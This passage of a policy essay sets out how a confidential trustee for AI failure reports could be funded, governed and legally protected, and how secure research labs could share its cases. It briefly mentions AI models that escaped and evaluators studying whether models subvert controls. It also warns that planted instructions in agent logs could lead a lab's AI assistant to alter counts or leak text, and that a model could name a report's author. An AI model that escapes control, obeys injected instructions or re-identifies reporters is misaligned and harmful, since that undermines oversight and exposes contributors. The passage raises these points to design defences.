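In aviation, the regulator, the FAA, pays the trustee but can't see who reported. In return it receives services including the alerts and, for urgent questions, an analysis of the relevant reports within two to ten business days. The FAA could cut the trustee's budget if it disliked the results, which is a weakness, but it has no commercial reason to hide a defect in a particular aircraft.

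A trustee funded by suppliers' membership fees is in a worse position. Suppose ten suppliers each pay a tenth of its budget, and it is about to publish a warning about the discharge tool. Even if the tool's supplier makes no threat, the trustee's director knows that losing this member would mean losing a tenth of the staff, and may convince themselves that the warning should wait for more evidence. Public money, a levy that suppliers can't withdraw, or fees paid several years ahead would each reduce that pressure.

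Voting rules can have the same effect. The Linux Foundation wants independent governance of SAFE, in which no single vendor or industry segment controls the findings. That is worth having, but it wouldn't stop vendors from voting together. If companies that build, host or sell AI held six of nine board seats, they could win every vote even though no single company had control. Governments would attend only as "non-controlling observers", and the pharmacist and the patient would probably have no seat.

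It seems safer to set certain duties that no vote can override than to give contributors a majority, because a hospital may be as keen as a supplier to hide an embarrassing case. The founding document could forbid the board to reveal a contributor's identity, tell any member early who reported, or block a warning about a danger to patients. ASRS has an advisory committee drawn from the aviation community, the FAA and the accident investigators.

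### Confidential reports and public lessons

Accascina argues in CircleID that SAFE should keep reports confidential and make lessons public by default. Any exception should be narrow, written down, open to review and limited in time. The company whose system failed could correct errors and point out concrete dangers, but it should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe. Otherwise, Accascina fears, damage to a company's reputation will quietly be treated as a danger to the public.

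For the discharge tool, the trustee might send the supplier its draft warning and allow ten working days for a reply. If the supplier objected that the text would help an attacker, the trustee might agree to remove one sentence for 60 days. If the supplier also objected that customers would panic, the trustee would publish anyway. None of this would delay the warning to hospitals. Each quarter, the trustee would report how many lessons it was holding back and why.

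Accascina would also let public-interest institutions such as the OECD help decide how SAFE classifies incidents and distributes its lessons, without giving them access to the confidential reports. One reader replied that getting companies to report at all is the harder problem. Pilots file reports because doing so gives them limited immunity, and lawmakers would struggle to offer the same to AI companies after a summer in which models escaped. Air traffic controllers can also see an aircraft stray without anyone reporting it, whereas the public learned of the escapes only when the companies chose to disclose them. Accascina conceded the point but answered, probably rightly, that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

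Medical device reporting shows what can happen when both the reports and the lessons stay secret. For about two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some manufacturers report familiar malfunctions in bulk summaries instead of filing each one in its public database. This spared the agency's reviewers a lot of repetition, but the summaries went into a database that doctors and patients couldn't search. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News, a news service, revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone there since 2016. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old records.

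A surgeon who checked the public database for stapler problems in 2016 would have found less than 1% of the reports. This secrecy protected the products. Nobody needed it to come forward, because manufacturers were legally required to report and the FDA could have removed the patients' details. ASRS, by contrast, hides the reporter and the airport but keeps the type of aircraft, so the NASA briefing can list a search of the database for one particular fault on the Boeing 737.

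An AI trustee should also name the product, though this will sometimes expose the contributor, for example when only two hospitals run version 4.2 of the discharge tool. The trustee can then warn the other hospital privately, tell the public that "recent versions" are affected, and publish the exact version number once more hospitals have installed it. This delay also shields the supplier a little from scrutiny, which is a reason to set the publication date in advance.

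### Splitting the identity key

Once NASA returns the strip, it can't ask the reporter anything else. This is a drawback for AI cases, because a trustee holding them may have new questions months later, when an update changes the tool's behaviour or somebody proposes a new use for the case. Keeping the names would solve this but create a dangerous list. Two bodies can share the job of keeping the list so that neither can read it alone.

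In the simplest version, the pharmacist's web form creates a random code and sends two messages. The trustee receives the report and the code. A second body, perhaps a professional association for pharmacists, receives the name and the code. When the trustee has a question, it sends the question and the code to the association, which forwards the question to the pharmacist and passes back the reply. Neither body has both the name and the report. However, the association does hold a list of everyone who has reported something, which might be enough for an employer trying to identify a critic.

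A stronger version encrypts the name and splits the key. The form creates a secret key K, uses it to encrypt the pharmacist's contact details, and then makes two shares:

K = K₁ ⊕ K₂

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings of bits and writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If K is 1011 and the form generates the random share K₁ = 0110, then K₂ has to be 1101. The trustee gets K₁ and the encrypted details, and the association gets K₂. If a thief steals everything the trustee has, K₁ doesn't help them find K, because every possible K is still equally likely. Real keys have 128 bits or more, so there are too many possible keys to try one by one. To contact the pharmacist, the trustee has to ask the association for K₂, and the association can refuse unless the pharmacist agreed to the purpose.

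The scheme depends on the two bodies being independent. If the same suppliers fund both, or one technician administers both servers, they are not independent in practice. If either body loses its share or closes, nobody can reach the contributor again. A third share, with any two enough to rebuild the key, would guard against that but would also give a conspirator more partners to choose from.

Encryption also doesn't protect the report itself, which the trustee has to read and which may identify the pharmacist even without a name. And a court with power over both bodies could order each to produce its share. The two bodies can limit that risk by agreeing beforehand to destroy their shares on a set date, say six months after the last question, after which the pharmacist, like the pilot, has the only proof.

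## What the law protects and what it can force open

A court can order the holder of a failure case to disclose it, even if they promised to keep it confidential. Deleting the contributor's name on a set date helps only if that date comes before the dispute, because a court can also order the holder to stop deleting. Statutes that forbid disclosure give much stronger protection than a promise, but several of them protect the company or the regulator's files and do little for the person who reported.

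### The Boston College interviews

In 2001, Boston College began sponsoring interviews with people who had taken part in the Northern Ireland conflict, including former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The federal appeals court in Boston described the arrangements in *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (1st Cir. 2012). The agreement for interviewees restricted access to the interviews until after their deaths and stated that "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me". Code letters replaced their names, and only the college's librarian and the project's director, the journalist Ed Moloney, were to have the key to the code.

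The librarian had warned Moloney that the college might not be able to refuse a court order. Moloney's contract therefore promised confidentiality only "to the extent American law allows", but the interviewees' agreement left those words out. A college spokesman later told Inside Higher Ed that the omission was "a shared regret and a shared responsibility".

In 2011, British authorities investigating the 1972 abduction and killing of Jean McConville used a treaty with the United States to demand confidential interviews held by Boston College. The college handed over those of one man who had died and contested the demand for most of the rest. It argued that confidential academic research deserved special protection, so judges should release only what was directly relevant. The First Circuit rejected this argument in *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (2013) and applied the ordinary relevance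 test. It also repeated an earlier holding that breaking a promise of confidentiality is not by itself a legal injury. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, laws that shield journalists' sources generally do not cover academics and do not apply in federal court, so they would not have helped either.

The interviewees' main safeguard was that judges read the material in private before releasing any of it. The trial judge read more than 170 interviews and ordered the college to hand over 85. In several cases this included everything a person had recorded, although only one or two of that person's interviews concerned McConville. The First Circuit cut the number to 11. For the interviewee known as "Z", it cut 42 interviews to 2.

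The code letter did not protect Z for long. In 2019, prosecutors played a jury extracts from two of Z's interviews, and the judge ruled that the speaker was the former IRA man Ivor Bell, according to The Irish News' *Former IRA man Ivor Bell cleared of Jean McConville charges* (2019). The judge then excluded the tapes. He found that the interviewees had spoken under a "false guarantee" of confidentiality, according to The Irish Times' *Ivor Bell ruling may jeopardise future Troubles prosecutions*. The jury acquitted Bell, so the broken promise helped him, but the acquittal came eight years after the demand for the tapes and after his name had become public.

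To avoid some of this, a trustee for AI failure cases should state the limit on confidentiality in the form the contributor signs, and should file each event separately. A judge who wants the apixaban case then has no reason to take the pharmacist's other reports.

### The ChatGPT logs

OpenAI told ChatGPT users that it would permanently erase a chat within 30 days after they deleted it, unless the law required otherwise. That exception applied in 2025, when the court hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most business users of its programming interface. It did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored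 their conversations.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A chat that an American user deleted in summer 2025 may therefore still exist.

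The publishers also wanted to read conversations. The two sides had agreed on a sample of 20 million, which OpenAI would strip of identifying details. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes it as a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. They disagreed over whether the publishers would get all of it. In its objection to the court, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were likely to concern their articles, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. It offered to search for those and hand them over. It also argued that removing identifying details cannot guarantee anonymity, and gave the AOL search histories as an example.

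Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards the judges relied on: reducing tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing identifying details, and placing the logs under a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence. The judges considered even unrelated conversations relevant because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Stein also found no rule requiring courts to choose the least intrusive method.

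OpenAI had relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court protected people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded. Stein replied that ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily. That is true of the users, but it would not be true of a patient whose chart a nurse had pasted into a chat.

OpenAI complied, and says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that its controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that the parties were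 to discuss privacy safeguards for these logs in a confidential conference.

In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, responds to OpenAI's privacy arguments by saying that a company that cared about privacy would not collect and keep so much data. A collector of failure cases can follow this advice for names and contact details, but not for the technical logs. It should also set its deletion schedule early, because once an organisation in the United States reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to keep the relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise it for deleting any.

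### What the statutory shields cover

Legislators have protected some safety reports by statute, but the protection goes to different people:

| Law | Mainly protects | Against |
|---|---|---|
| US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act | Health care providers and staff who report | Lawsuits, regulators, retaliation |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 on aviation | The reporter and people named in the report | Employers and authorities seeking to punish them |
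| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The company's secrets and the authority's investigation | Disclosure by officials |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Reports in the regulator's files | Public-records requests |

Under the 2005 US patient safety law, a hospital can send a report to a patient safety organisation, a body listed by the federal health department for this purpose. The report and the analysis the hospital prepared for it are then privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain them or use them in court. A judge can release them for a criminal case only after reviewing them privately, and only if they contain important evidence of a crime and that evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

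The privilege does not cover original records. If Ruth Ames had suffered a stroke after missing her apixaban, her lawyer could still demand her chart, the discharge letter and the tool's query log, but not the hospital's written analysis of why the tool read only one list. The company that sells the tool is not a health care provider, so this law's privilege does not cover its internal investigation. An AI trustee would have to qualify as a patient safety organisation, or work through one, to offer hospitals this protection.

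The European aviation regulation gives individuals more protection. Since November 2015, it has required pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report certain events, and it lets them report other events voluntarily. Authorities may not use the reports to assign blame, and national databases may not contain the names of the people involved. Employers may not punish the reporter or anybody the report mentions. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a manifest, serious disregard of an obvious risk. National criminal law still applies, so the regulation requires safety authorities and the justice system to agree in advance how to share information.

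A similar rule for hospitals would protect Dr Lin, who signed the faulty letter, as well as the pharmacist who reported it. It would also bind the employer, unlike the American aviation waiver, which only the regulator grants.

The EU AI Act is much less useful to contributors. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 for a death and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, as Sidhu and colleagues summarise it. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of investigations, and to request only the data they strictly need. It allows them to issue warnings, but has no specific provision for hiding the identity of the employee who noticed the failure. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider before the authorities, so the Act gives it no way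 to keep the case from the provider.

Article 78 has applied since August 2025 and Article 73 since 2 August 2026. But Pustozerova and colleagues note that amendments have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The same chapter defines high-risk systems, so a company could argue that it has little to report until those requirements apply. The duty to keep logs for six months is also in that chapter.

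California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people could die or suffer serious injury imminently. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, as are reports from employees and the companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition of an incident and also exempts the reports from public-records requests.

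This kind of exemption is weaker than a privilege. It stops a journalist from getting the file from the state, but an injured person who sues the company can still ask a judge to order the company to produce its own copy. Neither law would cover the apixaban case, because a drug missing from one letter is far below their threshold.

### When a redacted record is still personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. It protects the pharmacist, Ruth, her daughter and Dr Lin for as long as somebody could identify them, but it doesn't protect Eastmoor Hospital's reputation, because the hospital is an organisation.

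In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained whose ability to identify people matters. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key, and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the Board had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed.

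The Court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. For the Board, which had the key, the coded comments were still personal data. For Deloitte they might not be, if it could not undo the coding or identify the writers by other reasonable means, such as combining the comments with other information. But the Board had to tell the writers about Deloitte either way, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on whether the collector can identify them.

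Whether the same version of the pharmacist's report is personal data can therefore depend on who holds it. It is personal data for a trustee that holds the key, for the hospital, which has the duty roster, and probably for a supplier that can find the session in its logs. It may not be personal data for a university researcher who has only the text, but the trustee still has to tell the pharmacist at the start that researchers will receive it.

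Whether a record is anonymous for a researcher can change over time, because the legal test considers the cost and time of identifying someone and the technology available. An AI agent can now search for a person's identity for a few dollars. If such a search has a realistic chance of success, the researcher can hardly claim that identification would take unreasonable effort. A record that was anonymous for a researcher in 2024 may therefore be personal data for the same researcher now, with all the legal duties that follow.

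In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a test of this kind into the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities objected in February 2026 that the wording went beyond the Court's decision and would narrow the definition of personal data. Until an amendment becomes law, a collector has to apply the Court's test to each recipient.

### Retaliation

Confidentiality protects contributors by keeping their names from their employers. Whistleblower laws become useful if confidentiality fails or the employee has spoken openly.

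Suppose an AI company dismisses a safety researcher who discussed an unreleased model with an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researcher says that talking to evaluators was part of the job and that the dismissal is punishment for giving a safety warning.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a rule about sensitive information while raising a real concern. A court would need to know what information the researcher shared and whether the company's rules allowed it.

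SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models from punishing employees for certain disclosures if those employees assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for other reasons.

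The Act also limits protection to disclosures made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The researcher would have protection for warning a manager about a catastrophic danger, but probably not for sending the same material to an outside evaluator, who is not on that list. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of the law, but it too protects only reports to public bodies and people inside the company.

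The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees and contractors who report through a company's own channel or to an authority, and in limited circumstances those who go public. To be protected, all of them need reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law. An AI tool can leave a medicine out of a letter without anyone breaking the AI Act, particularly while the Act's high-risk requirements are on hold.

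The pharmacist would therefore be better protected under health law. California forbids hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about patient care to the hospital, its accreditor or a government agency. The federal patient safety law protects good-faith reports to a patient safety organisation. Neither law would cover a report to a private AI trustee unless the trustee was one of these recipients, so legislators who want people to use such trustees should add them to the list.

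Even under a good whistleblower law, the pharmacist would normally have to give up confidentiality to win a case, because proving that the hospital punished them for reporting means admitting that they wrote the report. The pharmacist therefore needs proof of the report's date, like the strip returned to the pilot.

### Fear of lawsuits

Companies may also avoid writing failures down. McGregor (2026) makes this argument in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, after eight years of building the AI Incident Database. Documenting an incident means documenting a harm, which a person suing for damages has to establish, so an engineer's frank account of what went wrong is useful evidence for the plaintiff. McGregor argues that the risk is growing because courts increasingly treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over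 social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending.

The argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the records that companies never wrote. McGregor's evidence is that companies have not contributed to shared databases as he had hoped, but they could have other reasons, such as embarrassment or competition. Many companies still collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without the word "harm". A company with no records also can't show a jury that it looked for problems and fixed them.

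McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This may help the company's engineers, but it doesn't help a second hospital that uses the same tool. It may also give companies less legal protection than they hope. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers communications about legal advice but not the underlying facts, so sending a copy of an ordinary error log to a lawyer doesn't make the log secret. For governments, McGregor suggests starting with security incidents, where reporting is less contentious, but this too would leave out the case of the missing apixaban.

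The objection to stronger privileges is that they can hide evidence from injured people. Suppose three hospitals had told a patient safety organisation that the tool was leaving out medicines before Ruth Ames had a stroke. If her hospital was one of the three, its report would help prove that it knew about the fault and kept using the tool. Her lawyer could obtain Ruth's records but might never learn that the reports existed.

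Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right in 2004 to see records of adverse medical incidents. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the family of a woman who had suffered a severe neurological injury asked for such records, and the hospital claimed that the federal patient safety law made some of them privileged. The state's supreme court sided with the family because Florida law already required hospitals to keep those records and let patients see them. A hospital could not make them secret by also placing them in its patient safety system.

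That seems a sensible boundary for AI. The law can protect the reporter's name and the frank analysis that people write to prevent another failure, while still letting a court obtain the original logs and any legally required reports. Publishing the lesson also helps. If a trustee has warned every hospital that the tool drops medicines after a patient changes ward, Ruth's lawyer can use the warning to show what the hospital and the supplier should have known, without learning who reported the problem.

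## Tiers of access and secure labs

Other hospitals can act on a short public warning, but a researcher looking for the cause needs logs that could identify Eastmoor Hospital. Tiered access gives each group the detail it needs, with stricter conditions for more detailed information.

NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, supports the same approach for AI systems. It argues that companies need to vet researchers before opening certain components to them, and to monitor and limit what they do. It also cites a proposal by the research centre GovAI for access tiers based on trust. A collection of failure cases could use four:

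| Tier | Contents | Users | Conditions | Sanction for misuse | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public patterns | Product, type of failure, what to check | Anyone | None | None | Colleagues may recognise the event |
| 2. Abstracted cases | Rewritten cases with suspected causes | Registered hospitals, researchers, patient groups and regulators | Proof of identity; a promise not to identify anyone or pass cases on | Loss of membership; a claim for breach of contract | One careless member can make a case public |
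| 3. Full records | Logs with exact wording and times, but no names | Vetted researchers | Approved project, training, secure lab, output check | Ban for the researcher, suspension for the institution, prosecution where the law allows | Researchers remember what they read |
| 4. Identities | Names and contact details | The trustee alone | Contributor's agreement to the purpose | Dismissal; prosecution where the law allows | Court orders, theft, collusion |

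### The pharmacist's case in each tier

In the public tier, the trustee might publish a two-sentence warning that the tool has left out medicines after patients changed wards and that staff should check the previous list before signing. Readers don't have to agree to any terms, so the trustee can't punish misuse. It should therefore publish only what it would be comfortable letting the hospital's managers read.

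Registered members, the second tier, would get the merged paragraph about several hospitals, with the product's name and, once enough hospitals run that version, the version number. The weakness of this tier is its size. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking a given case in a year, the chance that at least one of 200 members leaks it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten vetted researchers, it is about 10%. The trustee should therefore edit second-tier material as if it will eventually become public. Supplier access is a separate decision, because the same cases may serve as hidden tests.

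The third tier holds the note "carry over, see old chart" in its original words, along with the query, the response, the model's settings and the exact time of every step. An invented patient replaces Ruth Ames. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent's components can run in parallel on machines whose clocks disagree, so a researcher may have to work out the order of events from the raw logs. The researcher can't do that if an editor has changed "18:42:07" to "this year".

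Only the fourth tier contains Dana Hale's name and telephone number. A researcher with a question for the pharmacist sends it to the trustee, which forwards it and removes identifying details from the answer.

### From application to published result

A secure lab is a controlled setting where approved people analyse records they cannot take away. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) developed the Five Safes, the usual framework for running such a lab, in the early 2000s. It divides the decision about access into questions about projects, people, settings, data and outputs.

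A university researcher might suspect that discharge tools leave more medicines out of letters at weekends. The researcher's application states the question, the records needed and who would benefit. A panel that includes a clinician, a privacy specialist and a patient then decides whether the project is a proper use of the cases. The panel would probably approve this project and refuse a consultancy that wanted to rank hospitals by how often their doctors sign faulty letters.

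The trustee then checks the researcher, who must take a course on confidentiality and pass a test. The researcher and the university both sign an agreement. The trustee also asks which hospitals the researcher has worked at and hides the cases that came from them, because someone who spent three years at Eastmoor might recognise its field names at once. The law can add a stronger deterrent than a contract. Researchers who use the ONS lab under the Digital Economy Act face up to two years in prison for unlawfully disclosing personal information.

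Researchers work on a remote desktop that has no internet connection or printer and does not let them copy text to their own computers. The lab records each session. Someone could still photograph the screen, which is one reason to vet the researchers as well as secure the computers.

The researcher gets only the data the question requires. In this project, that means cases involving discharge tools, with a random code for each hospital and the day of the week instead of the date. The pharmacist's case appears as a Sunday event at hospital 17.

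After a few weeks, the researcher asks to take out a table and two charts. Trained staff from outside the project check them for identifying details, and the researcher can publish only what the staff release.

The five parts are meant to compensate for one another. A public table needs no vetted readers because its data are already safe. Full agent logs are much less safe, so nearly all the protection has to come from vetting the people, securing the setting and checking the outputs.

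### A table the lab must hold back

Output checkers begin with the minimum cell size, but a table can satisfy that rule and still expose people. Suppose the lab requires at least ten reports in every published count, and the researcher submits this table (the figures are invented):

| Version of the tool | Omissions reported | Letters signed by a junior doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 46 | 19 |
| 4.2 | 12 | 12 |

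Every number in the table is above ten, but only two hospitals run version 4.2, and the second row shows that junior doctors signed every faulty letter either hospital reported. A manager at Eastmoor who knows that the hospital reported an omission can rule out all the senior doctors. If Dr Lin was the only junior doctor on duty that weekend, the manager can identify Dr Lin from the table.

The checkers could ask the researcher to merge the rows, giving 58 omissions and 31 letters signed by junior doctors. This works only if the lab has never released the row for version 4.1. If another project published that row last spring, a reader can recover the withheld one by subtracting 46 from 58 and 19 from 31. The checkers therefore need a searchable record of everything they have released, including results for other researchers.

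The checkers also have to review material other than tables. A chart can show one unusual case as a lone dot, and a program can contain a line of log text that the researcher pasted in while fixing a bug. Quotations from logs are the hardest to judge, because an agent researcher often needs the exact words to make a point. In the apixaban case, the checkers might release "an instruction that referred to an older record" and keep "carry over, see old chart" inside the lab.

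### Sending the code to the data

OpenSAFELY, which researchers at the University of Oxford and their partners built in 2020, goes further and gives researchers no direct access to the records. It analyses English family doctors' records inside the data centres of the companies that already store them. Researchers write their programs using made-up patient data in the same format. OpenSAFELY then runs the programs on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. It also publishes a log of the programs it runs, so outsiders can see what researchers asked. Its first large study of Covid-19 deaths used the records of 17 million adults.

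A trustee could copy much of this. It could publish a few hundred invented agent logs and let anyone use them to write a program that counts how often a tool queries only the open medication list. The trustee would then run the program on the real logs and return the count. Hardware enclaves can do something similar for testing a supplier's model.

The output check is still necessary, and someone has to read the code as well as the result, because a program can hide confidential information in a result that looks harmless. For example, it might return 40 if a particular hospital has filed a report and 50 if it hasn't.

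The method suits questions that a researcher already knows how to ask. Somebody had to read a few logs and notice the two lists before anyone could write a program to look for unread medication lists. A sensible division is to let a few vetted people read records to find new kinds of failure and to require everyone else to send code.

### When approved users are the leak

UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, shows the risk of relying too heavily on vetting. In April 2026, sellers on Alibaba's Chinese shopping sites advertised what appeared to be data on the volunteers. The data contained no names or addresses. UK Biobank traced it to three research institutions that had obtained access legitimately, and suspended them. *Rethinking healthcare data governance* (Martland, 2026) describes the alarm that the breach caused in medicine.

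UK Biobank had approved the institutions and bound them by contract, but a copy of the data still leaked. Suspending an institution punishes it but doesn't retrieve the data. The copy had no names, but that may not protect participants much, because an AI agent can now do a lot to identify people from a few dates and diagnoses. For failure cases, individual records should therefore never leave the secure lab, no matter who requests them.

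Vetted organisations are also attractive targets for attackers, even when their staff behave well. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for the leading companies, described two attacks. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and it spent more on security afterwards. If a trustee sent full records to twenty organisations like this one, the records' safety would depend on the defences of all twenty, not only on its own.

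### AI assistants inside the lab

Researchers now expect to use an AI assistant for coding and for reading long logs. A secure lab can't allow an assistant that runs on an AI company's servers, because every prompt would send part of a record outside the lab, possibly to the supplier whose tool failed.

A model running on the lab's own computers avoids that, but Wen and Li found that a model can recognise people even without web search. It might name a report's probable author to a researcher who asked only for a summary. The output check would come too late, since the researcher would already have read the name.

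The trustee can reduce this risk before it admits a model. It could ask some contributors for permission to test candidate models on their cases, and count how many people each model names. It could then choose a model that names few people but still reads logs well. A filter can also hide any personal name that appears in the assistant's answers but not in the record. Neither step would stop a determined researcher from getting a description that fits only one person out of the assistant, so the lab should keep the prompts and have someone review a sample.

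Unlike most health records, some logs of agent failures still contain hidden instructions that an attacker planted to mislead the agent. The lab's AI assistant may follow these instructions when it reads the logs. Without an internet connection, it can't send data out, but it could alter a count or copy text from the records into a file that the researcher later asks to export. An assistant that reads logs should therefore not have permission to write files, and a separate assistant can write the code.

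Researchers may also want to train a model on the cases. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential accuses some researchers of treating AI as an excuse to disregard patients. It also says that the preprint of a flagship model trained on English patient records contains no evidence of the success its makers claimed. Even a successful model would be difficult to release from a secure lab, because a model can memorise passages of its training data and a checker can't inspect billions of numbers as they would a table. It is safer to keep the trained model in the lab and release measurements of how well it works.

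### When the company runs the lab

In autumn 2026, AI companies began admitting outside evaluators to their offices. Much like researchers in a secure lab, the evaluators are vetted and work on company equipment, but the company they are examining decides what they can see and what they can take away.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company gave a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but that outsiders could see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in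 predefined categories, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

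OpenAI's scheme is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can ask them to redact or delay what they publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

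Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give the complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary scheme but concludes, it seems rightly, that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

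The rules on conversations matter most to an employee who wants to report a failure. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with an employee who contacts it without OpenAI's pre-approval, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

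Under the first rule, the employer learns which employees want to talk, which a trustee exists to prevent. The second rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

A trustee's lab should borrow the best of these terms by defining the grounds for redaction in advance, letting researchers disclose every redaction, and setting an end date for any delay. But the trustee should decide whether a passage qualifies for redaction, because a supplier that judges its own secrets will be tempted to redact too much.

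### Letting a regulator choose

The EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators, rather than companies, decide which researchers get access to unpublished data. Under Article 40, researchers can seek this data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to study risks such as harm to minors or to elections. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. If it approves the application, it orders the company to provide access.

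The company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change the request. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The regulator then decides.

This is a better balance than leaving redaction to the company. But although the largest platforms came under the Act in August 2023, researchers could not apply for this kind of access until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Companies have also resisted a simpler right in the same article, which gives researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to this data.

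An AI trustee should publish how many applications it receives, how many it refuses and how long applicants wait. Without those figures, outsiders may not be able to tell a lab that admits almost nobody from one that works well.

### Who gets left out

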